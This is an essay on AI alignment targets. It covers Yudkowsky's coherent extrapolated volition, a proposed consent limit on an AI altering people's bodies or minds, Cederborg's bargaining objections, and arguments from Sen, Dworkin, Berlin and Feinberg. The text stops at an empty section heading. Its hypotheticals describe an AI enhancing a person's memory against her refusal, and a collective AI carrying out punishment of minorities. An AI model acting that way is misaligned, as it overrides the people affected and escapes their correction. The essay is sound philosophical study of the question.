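# Consent as a limit on AI that pursues idealized preferences

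## Idealized preferences, actual refusals and the designs that combine them

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act in line with human purposes and values. The technical part concerns how to make a machine reliably pursue a goal, and the rest concerns which goal to give it. People often ask for things on false information, and a very capable machine could carry out a mistaken request in full. Some proposals would therefore have the AI pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and had longer to reflect, rather than what they ask for. These idealized preferences are called extrapolated preferences.

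When an AI can act on a person's body or mind, the person's extrapolated preferences may conflict with their actual refusal. For example, someone may refuse a treatment that the AI predicts a better-informed version of them would welcome. One response is a hybrid design, in which the AI pursues extrapolated preferences but may alter a person's body or mind only if that person has actually agreed.

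### From requests to extrapolated preferences

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) orders the possible targets for alignment so that each fixes a fault in the one before. An AI could follow instructions to the letter, but this easily goes wrong. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent that had learned to maximise its score circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. An AI could follow what the person meant, but people can intend foolish things. It could infer preferences from behaviour, but it would then conclude that addicts prefer the drug and that people resigned to hardship want very little. Finally, it could follow what Gabriel calls informed preferences, which are what a person would want if rational and informed. This removes the errors that come from missing facts and bad reasoning.

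Gabriel thinks an AI with this target may still need limits on what it may do, because a fully informed person could still want to hurt themselves or other people. His worry is about bad ends, whereas a consent limit guards against pursuing a good end by a means the person has refused, which he does not discuss at this point.

The standard illustration of extrapolation comes from the AI theorist Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses that it is in A and asks a helper for that box, but the helper knows that the diamond is in B. Giving Fred A would honour his request but leave him with an empty box. On Yudkowsky's account, Fred wants B in the sense that matters, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this deeper want Fred's volition, as distinct from his decision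 to ask for A.

He also lists what the helper might do: advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand over B, destroy A with a flamethrower, secretly move the diamond into A, or let Fred make his mistake and learn from it. Most of these leave Fred with the diamond, or at least able to get it, but they differ in how much of the choosing he does. If the helper opens the boxes, Fred makes an informed decision. If the helper hands over B, Fred receives what he would have chosen, without having chosen it. If the helper moves the diamond, Fred gets the box he named and never learns that anyone intervened. Few people would mind these differences much when the prize is a diamond, but they would be the central issue if Fred were choosing between two operations on his brain.

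### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), extends the idea from Fred to everyone alive. Under CEV, an AI would act on the wishes that humanity's extrapolated preferences agree on. The proposal's main clauses describe how to idealize a person and then what to do with the results.

Two of the idealizing conditions are that people know more and that they think faster, which Yudkowsky extends to thinking better. Another is that they be more the people they wish they were. He again uses Fred as the example, who has now decided to kill a man called Steve. Fred gives public-spirited reasons, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky also requires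 that people have "grown up farther together", because someone who reached every conclusion alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what people would come to want in the company of others.

Under the remaining clauses, the AI acts where extrapolated wishes converge and leaves options open where they do not. Yudkowsky takes into account how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and self-contradictory preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example that nearly everyone, on reflection, would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but they would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

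Yudkowsky intends this as an initial dynamic, the procedure the programmers start with, which may later replace itself with whatever humanity's extrapolated preferences choose. He declines to write a bill of rights into it, mainly because he does not trust any programmer to choose the correct rights for everyone. Nobody has built such a system, and Yudkowsky says explicitly in the 2004 essay that he is describing the aim, not the engineering. Arbital also lists the proposal as unsuitable for a first attempt at advanced AI, because it requires confidence that one can align a machine with a very complicated target.

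CEV as stated does not require consent. Yudkowsky gives an example of a future that might shock people today, in which everyone is uploaded, meaning transferred from a brain to a computer, "whether they like it or not". He does not recommend it, but he thinks humanity's extrapolated preferences might permit people to affect one another without consent, and he is unsure whether that would be bad.

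Yudkowsky writes in the essay that the initial dynamic should be conservative about "yes" and listen carefully for "no". The "no" he has in mind comes from extrapolated future selves. If there is an 80% chance that our distant descendants-in-thought prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, he says, that is a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The rule makes it harder for a remote prediction to justify a positive change, which would help some people who object to being changed, but it gives their objection no special standing. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky demotes the rule to a feature of a pleasant world that CEV might choose, and he would include it in the initial dynamic only if it does not obstruct later revision.

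### How far a prediction lies from a decision

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to describe how far an extrapolated wish is from what a person now thinks. He measures it by how hard the wish would be to explain to the present person and how firm the steps of the extrapolation are. The person's actual decision is "ground zero". At short distance, the person would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it, as Fred would with box B. At medium distance, the person would agree only after extended education and argument, but the wish would then seem obvious in retrospect. At long distance, the present person would find the wish incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

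The scale was not designed to address consent, but it roughly indicates how hard a consent limit would be to satisfy. At short distance, a conversation is usually enough. The AI explains, and the person agrees to what it predicted they would want. At medium distance, getting permission might take years, and the person may never choose to put in that time. At long distance, the present person cannot understand what the AI is asking, so it is doubtful that any answer could count as informed. The conflict between idealized preferences and consent is therefore worst where the AI expects to do the most good by changing people in ways they cannot yet appreciate. It also arises at short distance, when someone declines to hear the explanation or is not persuaded by it.

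Yudkowsky holds that, between human beings, if Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons are that people are bad at extrapolating one another and have an evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives for their supposed good. He allows exceptions, such as parents and children. He does not extend the rule to powerful AI, where he says only that different precautions apply. His hesitation is understandable, because both reasons concern human failings, and a machine might predict people better than we do and have no urge to interfere. If a refusal still binds such a machine, it must be for some other reason.

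More accurate prediction would not remove the conflict between a person's refusal and their idealized preferences. A person can refuse something now even if the AI correctly predicts that they would agree to it in circumstances that have not come about, so a designer has to decide whether the refusal or the prediction governs the AI's conduct.

### Consent, refusal and violation

Actual consent is permission a person has given, while hypothetical consent is permission they have not given but would give under specified conditions. Yudkowsky describes his idealization as an approximation to inserting new knowledge into a mind, having the person think for a year, and seeing what opinion emerges after fifty years of growing up. The same person might say no after gaining the new knowledge and yes after the fifty years, so a claim of hypothetical consent means little until someone specifies the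 conditions.

A modification is a change to a person's body or mind, and a refuser is someone who now says no to a modification of themselves. Many people have neither refused nor consented because nobody has asked them. A rule that requires actual consent protects these people too, unlike one that only honours refusals. A violation is a modification made without the consent that the limit requires, even if the person would have agreed if asked.

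Such a limit can take the form of a side constraint, a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) that Gabriel applies to rights. A side constraint limits what an agent may itself do, and the agent may not break it even to reduce the number of times others break it. An AI under a side constraint against modifying people who refuse would not modify one refuser to stop someone else from modifying five.

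### Ada refuses

A hypothetical case shows why these distinctions matter. Ada is a healthy adult, and an AI can give her a lasting memory enhancement without her cooperation. It has offered, and she has refused. Her refusal puts nobody else at risk. The AI is 95% confident that she would accept if she were better informed. That prediction is about Ada with more facts but her present memory, so the enhancement itself doesn't contribute to the predicted acceptance.

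*Pure extrapolation.* The AI aims at what the better-informed Ada would want, and nothing else restricts it. Ada's refusal counts as evidence about what that is, and the AI has already taken it into account in arriving at 95%. Write *b* for the benefit if the prediction is right and *h* for the harm if it is wrong. A simple version of this design enhances her whenever 0.95*b* is greater than 0.05*h*, that is, whenever the harm would be less than nineteen times the benefit. A subtler version would also predict whether the better-informed Ada would want the AI to override her present self. The 95% doesn't cover this, since she might accept the enhancement and still object to having it forced on her. If the AI predicted that she would not want the override, it would leave her alone, but only for as long as it predicted that. This example assumes that the extrapolation favours going ahead, since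 otherwise the designs would not differ in what the AI does.

Under *pure obedience*, the AI does as it is told, so Ada keeps the memory she has. But it also hands Fred the empty box, and it would enhance Ada if she asked for the procedure while plainly misunderstanding what it does. It protects Ada only because she gives the orders. If it answered to her brother and he told it to enhance her, it would. Obedience to a user and respect for the consent of the person affected are easy to confuse because the user is so often the person affected.

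In the hybrid design, the AI aims at what a better-informed Ada would want, but it may not use the enhancement until the actual Ada agrees. Without her consent, it can still tell her the facts behind its prediction, answer her questions, or build her a searchable diary, which wouldn't alter her brain. If Ada hears everything and still refuses, she goes without the enhancement, even if the AI was right about what a better-informed Ada would want. The limit doesn't apply to Fred, because giving him a different box doesn't modify him, so the AI is free to give him B.

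If a hundred people in Ada's position all keep refusing, and the AI's confidence is well calibrated, pure extrapolation gives about 95 of them something they would have accepted with better information, and imposes on about five a change they would have rejected even then. The hybrid spares the five but withholds the benefit from the 95, which is a real loss that its defenders should admit. But pure extrapolation violates consent in all hundred cases, because correctly predicting that someone would agree is not the same as having their permission. Whether the 95 have a complaint against it is perhaps the deepest disagreement in the subject.

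Developers already combine idealized preferences with deference to actual decisions, in a milder form. *Claude's Constitution*, which the AI company Anthropic published on 21 January 2026 (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*), sets out how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic applies an idealized standard to users' reliance on the model, which is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For risky choices within a person's own life, it defers to the person's actual decision but lets the model voice concern. It adds seven hard constraints, which restrict what Claude itself does and do not direct it to prevent others from doing the same things. This is close to the structure of a side constraint. However, none of the seven concerns consent to a modification, so the document is a precedent for the form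 of a consent limit more than for its content. Anthropic also acknowledges that the models may not always behave as the document intends.

Someone designing the hybrid for Ada, or judging a design that somebody else proposes, has these decisions to make:

1. Whether to write the consent limit in from the start, or leave the extrapolation to produce one if people would want it.
2. Whether a predicted yes from a better-informed Ada can replace a yes from Ada, and, if it cannot, why her refusal binds.
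3. Whether the limit should be a side constraint, a consideration with lexical priority (settled before anything else counts, except to break ties) or a heavy weight that enough benefit can outbalance.
4. Which changes count as modifications, given that a persuasive conversation also alters a mind, and what Ada must know and be free to do for her yes to count.
5. How the AI should act when it cannot tell whether a step would modify someone without consent.
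6. Whether there is a threshold, an amount of harm at stake above which the limit gives way, and where it lies.
7. How to find out whether the limit holds when a capable AI is searching for the most effective route to its target.

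## Whether to build the limit in or leave it to the extrapolation

A designer who wants Ada's refusal to count can write a consent limit into the AI before switching it on. The designer could also leave the limit out, reasoning that an AI that acts on people's extrapolated preferences will adopt one if they would want it on reflection. Yudkowsky left it out of CEV, but he guesses that whatever replaces the initial dynamic will contain a bill of rights, possibly one that binds every later system.

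### Yudkowsky's case for leaving rights out

Yudkowsky treats the initial dynamic as a way of asking what humanity wants built, and he tries to keep everything else out of it, including rules he likes. For example, he thinks people might live well under an AI that set a few background rules, simple enough for anyone to learn, and did not optimize the details of individual lives. But this is a guess, and each guess that programmers build in adds another possible mistake. He argues that a good initial dynamic can work out such rules without the programmers' help.

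He distrusts all programmers, including himself, and says that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. People also care about hundreds of things, and a powerful AI that enforced only ten of them might sacrifice the others, for instance by taking away people's liberty to keep them safe. Moral views also change. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who program a superintelligence with their own values and commit the future to glorious death in combat. Programmers today could be just as wrong about something without knowing it.

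This worry is less serious for a consent limit than for a whole moral code. In the hybrid design the AI still aims at people's extrapolated preferences, so it doesn't lose a value because the programmers forgot to list it. There is also less to get wrong. If a programmer had a 70% chance of stating any one right correctly, in line with Yudkowsky's three errors in ten, and the errors were independent, the chance of stating all ten correctly would be under 3%. A single consent rule would still have a 30% chance of being wrong, and a badly drafted one could do great harm in the hands of a very powerful machine, for example by forbidding the care of infants, who cannot consent.

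Yudkowsky checks his policy by imagining programmers from al-Qaeda who sincerely want to avoid ruining the future. Neither he nor they would want the other to write their moral certainties into an AI. Each could advise the other to consult everyone's extrapolated preferences instead, so he follows that advice himself. Most lists of rights do badly on this test. A consent limit does better, because each side has some reason to accept a rule that also protects its own members from having their minds remade by the other. Someone who was confident of winning, or who thought it a duty to convert people by any means, would still reject it.

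Yudkowsky's other main argument is that rules are easier to add than to remove. He makes it most fully when discussing why the AI should not give every individual their own extrapolated wish, which would avoid any tyranny of the majority. He thinks this might be a sensible arrangement to end with, but a bad one to start from. Somebody first has to decide who counts as an individual and how one person's wishes interact with another's. If the programmers fix those rules and then give each person control only within them, humanity has no procedure left for revising the rules. A collective procedure can turn itself into an individual one, but not the reverse. He says he would advocate starting with the individual procedure if the asymmetry ran the other way.

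This is a good argument against starting with a separate domain for each person, but it has less force against a consent limit, which takes only one kind of decision away from the collective. Some of what a consent limit would prevent is also hard to undo. If humanity later concluded that the compulsory uploading Yudkowsky imagines had been wrong, it might have no way to restore the people who had been uploaded. It might never even reach that conclusion, because the AI would already have changed the people doing the reflecting. A designer who wants to keep options open therefore has reason to forbid early modifications as well as to avoid permanent rules.

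Whether a temporary limit satisfies both concerns depends largely on what can end it. If it binds only the initial dynamic, it is a fairly small restriction, since the initial dynamic can work out what should replace it without operating on anyone. But then Ada is safe only until the replacement arrives. If the limit binds the successor too, it is the kind of permanent commitment that Yudkowsky wants to avoid. A designer could let each person waive the limit for themselves, but a majority still couldn't waive it for anyone else, and Yudkowsky is unwilling to settle that question in advance.

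He accepts that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision, and that if coercing individuals is always wrong, he is wrong to design an initial dynamic that allows it. He used to be a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest nonconsensual touch. He became less sure because he came to think that much of human life, including the good parts, depends on people affecting one another without permission. His case therefore rests on moral uncertainty, and it will be less persuasive to anyone more confident than he is that a refusal should be binding.

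### Rovner's objection

At the end of the essay, Yudkowsky answers questions from readers. One of them, Christian Rovner, was troubled by two passages. In one, Yudkowsky considers that he might turn out to be in a libertarian 5% of humanity and to have thrown away his one chance to free everyone, and says "the hell with it". In the other, he accepts that 80% of humanity might agree among themselves and vote to disenfranchise the remaining 20%.

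Yudkowsky replied that Rovner's discomfort came from believing in inalienable rights, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them. He said an AI can learn about such a right only from the people who perceive it, and if most of extrapolated humanity does not perceive it, the majority might win. He asked whether Rovner would want a minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him if he did not share it. Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves." Yudkowsky said this was an individual procedure, which he had already rejected as a starting point. When Rovner protested that libertarians do not impose their will on others, Yudkowsky told him to take one more step and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Rovner said he thought he understood, but it still felt uncomfortable.

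Yudkowsky treats a rule that protects Ada from the majority as an imposition comparable to what the majority might do to her, but the two affect people differently. If the majority may not modify Ada, they fail to get something they want, but their own bodies and minds stay as they are. If they may modify her, her body and mind are changed. Rovner's phrase "over themselves" identifies this difference, which Yudkowsky's answer doesn't address. Yudkowsky is right that a programmer who protects Ada settles a moral question for humanity without asking humanity, but a programmer who leaves the decision to the extrapolated majority also settles that question without asking Ada.

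### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky concedes to Rovner that CEV could in theory do terrible things. As a safeguard, he relies on what he calls a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the extrapolated outcome before the AI brings it about and answers only yes or no. He does not rely on the rule about listening carefully for "no", which he had already demoted.

The judge can answer only yes or no, so that nobody can use the inspection to steer the result. Yudkowsky would let the programmers switch the AI off but not adjust what it produces. He would also limit them to about three attempts at a starting procedure, because with more they could rig the future by picking and choosing. Arbital suggests enforcing the yes-or-no limit by putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing beyond the answer.

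A judge of this kind would have trouble interpreting a shocking outcome. Yudkowsky thinks that any good future will horrify present people in some respect, as the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800. Even most abolitionists of 1800, he says, would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He lists compulsory uploading among the things that might shock us in the same way, so a judge who saw it could not conclude that the extrapolation had gone wrong. Yudkowsky admits that if he wrote down ten dilemmas of this sort, he would not answer all ten correctly. He is also unsure whether the finished theory will need a judge.

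The judge might well stop a future that was terrible for nearly everyone. A lone refuser gets much less protection, because the judge can't approve the outcome and exempt her from it. It is hard to imagine a tolerant person rejecting a good future for billions because the AI would enhance one woman's memory against her will.

Arbital describes a more elaborate check for the case where most of humanity turns out to be selfish even after extrapolation. The AI extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, and these extrapolated contributors vote yes or no on what it has extrapolated for everyone. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of them that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This might stop the AI from acting for a humanity that wanted slaves,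 but it would not necessarily help Ada, because the extrapolated contributors might sincerely think the enhancement good for her.

### Fanatics and the random draw

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which targets would be safe to give a powerful AI, thinks the problem lies in the collective target itself. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) examines a version of CEV in which people settle their disagreements through a kind of parliament. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested the parliament for one person torn between several moral theories, and Arbital applies it to all of humanity. Each extrapolated person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain and vote. They must bargain as if someone will draw one vote at random and carry it out, although nobody will. This gives minorities some bargaining power, since even a small group has a chance of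 winning the imaginary draw.

Cederborg assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly. He then supposes that a small number of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and sincerely want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. The bargaining goes as follows:

1. The fanatics' delegates intend to vote for the maximum punishment. In a random draw, even a few votes would give it some chance.
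2. The heretics' delegates have to treat that chance as real, because the rules tell them to.
3. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one, so the heretics' delegates offer to vote for a lesser punishment.
4. Nearly everyone votes for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out, although the fanatics would have lost an ordinary majority vote.

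An example with invented numbers shows how bad the lesser punishment could be. Suppose the fanatics are 1% of humanity, and a heretic values the best future at 1, an empty future at 0 and the maximum punishment at −10,000. Without a deal, the heretics' delegates expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10,000, or about −99. They would accept any certain punishment less bad than that, even one almost 99 times as bad as their best future is good. The worse the maximum punishment is, the worse the compromise they would accept, and Cederborg thinks that a clever enough AI could always devise something far worse than whatever the delegates were about to accept.

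The example would fail if the lesser punishment already came close to the maximum possible suffering, because the heretics would then gain little by agreeing to it. It would also fail if nobody's extrapolated preferences were this cruel. But the mechanism does not depend on extreme cases. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg observes that the more harm a person wants to inflict on others, the more they must offer for that person's vote. Someone who wanted to do only minor harm would still get some concession.

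Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a 2023 note on Arbital. In his version, 1% of people would prefer to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If bargaining starts from a random draw, the others' expected value without a deal is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1% could demand the entire future in return for doing no harm. He called this more than enough reason not to start from a random draw. He added that anyone who cannot reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

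That admission weakens Yudkowsky's 2004 case for leaving rights out, which relied on programmers being more likely to go wrong with a list of rights than with a collective procedure. The admission showed that a collective procedure could also have a potentially fatal flaw. However, he conceded only that the random draw is a bad starting point. He did not concede that all collective targets are unsafe, that each person needs a say over preferences about that person, or that the programmers should write in any rights.

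### Dave's knuckles and the case against group targets

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that changing the starting point does not help, because other ways of combining preferences also have serious faults. If the delegates know that the majority will win, a united 51% can have the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible, even if the 51% barely care about it. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would usually deter them, but a sufficiently powerful AI removes that risk.

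Another method adds up everyone's preferences after rescaling each person's scores to have the same variance, which is meant to give people equal weight. Cederborg points out that this gives control to someone who cares about exactly one option. If there are *n* options and Bob scores one 1 and the rest 0, the standard deviation of his scores is about 1/√*n*, so rescaling puts his favourite about √*n* above the rest. A person who scores half the options 1 and half 0 has a gap of only 2 between the two halves. Bob therefore outweighs nearly √*n*/2 such people. To outweigh eight billion, he needs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, and the AI could choose among far more possible successors than that.

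Cederborg concludes that the fault lies in any AI that does what a group wants. In his clearest example, Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who likes doing so. Everyone else wants him to stop being like that, and they all agree that everyone feels equally strongly about it. The AI can change Dave without side effects, and nobody involved has any views about autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants must change him, but an AI that gives each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them it adopts must leave him alone. No AI can do both, so anyone who wants to guarantee that influence has to give up on building an AI that does what a group wants.

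The argument is valid, but it sets aside the views about autonomy that real people have and that Yudkowsky is counting on. If enough people would want Dave left alone, CEV would leave him alone. The example shows that his safety would then depend on what other people happened to think, but not that he would probably come to harm. That dependence is a serious objection for anyone who believes that Dave's refusal should settle the matter.

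Cederborg also makes the stronger claim that almost any individual should expect a group target to be very bad for them, because there is no reason to think the group's preferences about them will be kind. But most people care about others to some extent, which is a reason to expect some kindness, though it may not be enough. Nobody has the evidence to say how much of this concern would survive extrapolation.

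His argument about the Last Judge is stronger. A veto may fail, and since designers could add one to almost any AI, its availability does not help them decide what the AI should aim at. By the same reasoning, a Last Judge does not replace a consent limit, since a designer could use both.

### Cederborg's rule

To fix the parliament, Cederborg proposes that the AI count a preference about Steve, who stands for any individual, only if it expresses concern for Steve's wellbeing or if Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics passes neither test, so their delegates have nothing to threaten the heretics with. Cederborg offers this as one of many possible designs, and he says that giving people this influence over preferences about them is necessary but not sufficient for safety.

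The rule does not protect Ada. Suppose her relatives want the AI to enhance her memory for her own good. Their wish expresses concern for her wellbeing, so the AI may count it however firmly she refuses. The test of what she would approve does not help, because failing it disqualifies only preferences that lack such concern. The test also relies on hypothetical consent, which may not bind her. Although the rule excludes malice, it allows the paternalism that a consent limit is mainly meant to prevent. It might not even protect Dave, if the others wanted to change him because they were worried about his joints. This is hard to reconcile with Cederborg's later requirement that the AI leave Dave alone.

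Cederborg's rule changes the AI's target, whereas a consent limit restricts how the AI may pursue its target. Cederborg concentrates on the target because a capable AI that aimed to hurt Steve would look for ways around any restriction on its conduct, and it could hurt him through whatever he cares about. A consent limit would not stop it from ruining Steve's surroundings or harming his projects, since neither is a modification of Steve. So a designer who worries about malice as well as paternalism has reason to want both protections.

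One commenter on Cederborg's 2023 post proposed two further constraints. People could ask to have knowledge of their existence deleted from other people's minds, so that nobody could refer to them. The AI could not place anyone in an outcome without their consent, and suicide would always be permitted. Cederborg agreed that these constraints would remove some bad outcomes, but said that the fanatics want all heretics punished, whoever they are, so forgetting particular heretics would not satisfy them. He also said that neither constraint gives Steve meaningful influence over which preferences about him the AI adopts.

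This is a good answer to the deletion proposal, which would also alter other people's memories, presumably without asking them. It is less convincing against the consent requirement, which, read literally, would rule out the lesser punishment because the victims would not agree to it. The requirement's main problem is that it rules out too much, since among billions of people somebody is likely to object to any future, including one in which the AI does nothing.

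Cederborg makes a similar point about a different repair, which would let delegates vote only for actions that make nobody worse off. With so many people affected, no such action exists, so the delegates would have nothing to vote on. The commenter's provision for suicide doesn't solve the problem either, since a person who can avoid an outcome only by dying hasn't freely agreed to it. A limit that applies only to modifications of body and mind is much easier to satisfy, because the AI can always comply by not modifying anyone who hasn't agreed.

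### What a final say costs

Even a narrow guarantee has a price, as the economist Amartya Sen proved. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from cases where other people's preferences should not matter, such as the colour of your own walls or whether you sleep on your back or your belly. He then asks what follows if a method for ranking social outcomes has to meet three conditions:

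- *Unrestricted domain.* The method works whatever preferences people have.
- *The weak Pareto principle.* If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the method ranks it higher.
- *Minimal liberty.* At least two people each have a final say over at least one pair of outcomes, so that the method ranks those two outcomes as that person does.

Sen's theorem is that no method can meet all three without sometimes producing a cycle, in which every outcome ranks below some other.

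Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) works through his example, which involves one copy of a scandalous book and two people, Lewd and Prude. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and likes least that nobody reads it. Each has the final say over whether he reads the book or nobody does. Lewd's choice ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", and Prude's ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads", so "Lewd reads" comes out on top. But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle requires "Prude reads" to rank higher, which completes the cycle.

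The result holds even if the two choices have no outcome in common. Suppose one person has the final say between *w* and *x*, and another between *y* and *z*. The first prefers *w* to *x*, the second prefers *y* to *z*, and both prefer *x* to *y* and *z* to *w*. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the social ranking is a cycle, with *w* above *x*, *x* above *y*, *y* above *z*, and *z* above *w*. If both people have the final say over the same pair, their choices conflict whenever they disagree about it.

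The same thing can happen with modifications. Suppose there is only one course of Ada's memory treatment, and her neighbour Ben could have it instead. Ada would most like nobody to have it, but she distrusts Ben and would rather have it herself than let him have it. Ben would most like Ada to have it, but would rather have it himself than let it go to waste. If each has the final say over their own brain, Ben gets the treatment, although both would prefer Ada to get it.

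This conflict matters for CEV because its central idea is to act on what people agree about, and a consent limit can stop the AI from doing something that everyone affected prefers to what actually happens. Yudkowsky could fairly object to building the limit in for this reason. But the conflict arises only when people have preferences about what happens to one another, as Ben does about Ada. Cederborg's rule would sometimes avoid it by ignoring those preferences. For example, if Ben wants Ada to have the treatment only because the idea amuses him, and she would not approve of the AI counting his wish, the AI disregards it. The designer is then applying the Pareto principle only to the preferences the AI counts, not to people's full preferences.

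Hoping that people will have few preferences of this kind is a poor basis for a guarantee, since the guarantee is most useful when other people do want to interfere. The philosopher Christian List reaches a related conclusion in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*. He finds that a version of Sen's paradox arises for the republican idea of freedom, on which a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. He argues that republicans cannot easily use the standard escapes that restrict the preferences people may have.

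Actual consent softens the result, because Ada can waive her own protection. The AI may tell her that Ben will take the treatment unless she does. Since she would rather have it herself than see him have it, she may agree, and then both of them get an outcome they prefer. Sen's framework doesn't allow this trade, because her preference between having the treatment and nobody having it fixes the social ranking of those two outcomes, even if she would gain by giving way. But if she refuses because she objects to bargaining over her own brain, the consent limit leaves her and Ben with an outcome they both like less than her having the treatment.

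## Whether a predicted yes can replace an actual one

Ada has refused the memory enhancement, and the AI predicts that she would accept it if she knew more. There are two reasons to respect her refusal anyway. The first is that the AI might be wrong about her. The second is that the decision is hers, so the AI has no permission to enhance her even if its prediction is right. Only the first reason weakens as the AI's predictions improve, so a designer who relies on it alone should expect to drop the consent limit once the AI is accurate enough.

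### Why a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement

John Rawls defended two principles of justice by arguing that people ignorant of their own talents and tastes would agree to them. In *The Original Position*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1973) grants that they would. But he says a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", and denies that hypothetical agreement is itself a reason to enforce the principles on people who never agreed to anything.

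Dworkin gives the example of two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, and the other refuses because he is about to win. Before the game, he might have agreed to a rule that such hands be thrown in. Dworkin thinks that saying so only draws attention to a different argument, that throwing the hand in is fair. If the player can answer that argument, the fact that he would have agreed gives him no further reason to throw the hand in.

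Dworkin also imagines someone who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning on Tuesday that it was valuable. It would be unfair to force the sale on Wednesday. This example is less useful for Ada, because the owner would have agreed when he knew less than he does now, whereas she would agree if she knew more. The poker example fits her case better. If a better-informed Ada would accept because the enhancement would help her work, the AI can give the actual Ada that reason. Even if the AI predicts that she would find it convincing, she has not agreed.

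Dworkin's argument doesn't protect Ada completely. He allows that fairness might justify throwing in the hand even if the player objects. An AI could likewise stop appealing to consent and claim only that the enhancement would do Ada good.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1958) describes how the attractive idea of being one's own master can turn into an excuse for coercion. People first divide themselves into a higher, rational self and a lower self driven by impulse. Someone then claims to know what the higher self wants, and may identify that self with a tribe, a church or a state. A ruler can then ignore what people say in the name of what they "really" want.

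Berlin grants that coercing people for their own good may sometimes benefit them, and may even enlarge their liberty. He calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to claim further that they have therefore chosen it, so that nobody has coerced them. A doctor who says "I forced this on you because you needed it" admits to something the patient can dispute, whereas one who says "you wanted this" denies that the patient has anything to complain about.

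An AI's prediction is easier to check than the wishes of the higher self Berlin described. Researchers could inform a sample of people like Ada and count how many accept, which would make it harder for anyone to invent her wishes. But CEV comes fairly close to the collective self that worried Berlin, and Ada's own extrapolated self might be in the minority.

### Sovereignty over one's own body

A defender of the limit needs to explain why Ada's good is not enough on its own to justify what an AI does to her. The philosopher Joel Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, does this by comparing a person to a sovereign state. A person's territory includes their body and their most important life decisions, and as long as they are capable of deciding, they decide what happens there. Sovereignty is all or nothing. A single foreign fishing boat infringes a country's sovereignty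 just as fighter jets over its capital do, although the jets are more serious. On this view, an AI could not excuse itself by saying that the enhancement was minor or the benefit large.

Feinberg lists four ways to relate a person's right to decide to that person's good:

1. The right is only a means to the good, so it lapses when it stops serving it.
2. The right and the good never conflict, because overruling someone always does them more harm than their foolish choice would.
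3. The right does not depend on the good, and it wins when the two conflict.
4. The right and the good both count, and somebody has to weigh them case by case.

Feinberg thinks that John Stuart Mill mostly held the first view. Mill argued that adults nearly always know their own interests better than officials do, so the state should leave them alone. That argument depends on officials being likely to make mistakes, so it would not apply to an AI that knew Ada's interests better than she did. Mill sometimes seems tempted by the second view, but Feinberg says that Mill never showed, and could not show, that interference does more harm than good in every case. Feinberg prefers the third view, that a person's life is their own and others must let them decide what to do with it, even when they put it at risk.

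He asks readers who find this absurd to imagine being the person overruled. You would welcome being set right about a fact, but you would not want someone who disagreed with you about which risks were worth taking to impose their better values on you. Ada is missing some facts, but that does not by itself support the AI's touching her brain, because people who want a mistake corrected usually want to be told about it, and the AI can tell her.

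Feinberg considers a case much like hers, in which someone manipulates a person without consent to widen that person's future choices. He calls this the most troublesome kind of manipulation, but still gives sovereignty priority. He says the same about rescuers who drag someone, kicking, out of a police state and into a democracy. The rescue leaves that person freer but violates their autonomy. Many people will be less sure of this than Feinberg. He admits that he cannot demonstrate his doctrine, and hopes that readers will recognise it in how they think about their own lives. He cannot point to any error made by someone who prefers to weigh the right against the good, as in the fourth view.

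### Enoch on what consent protects

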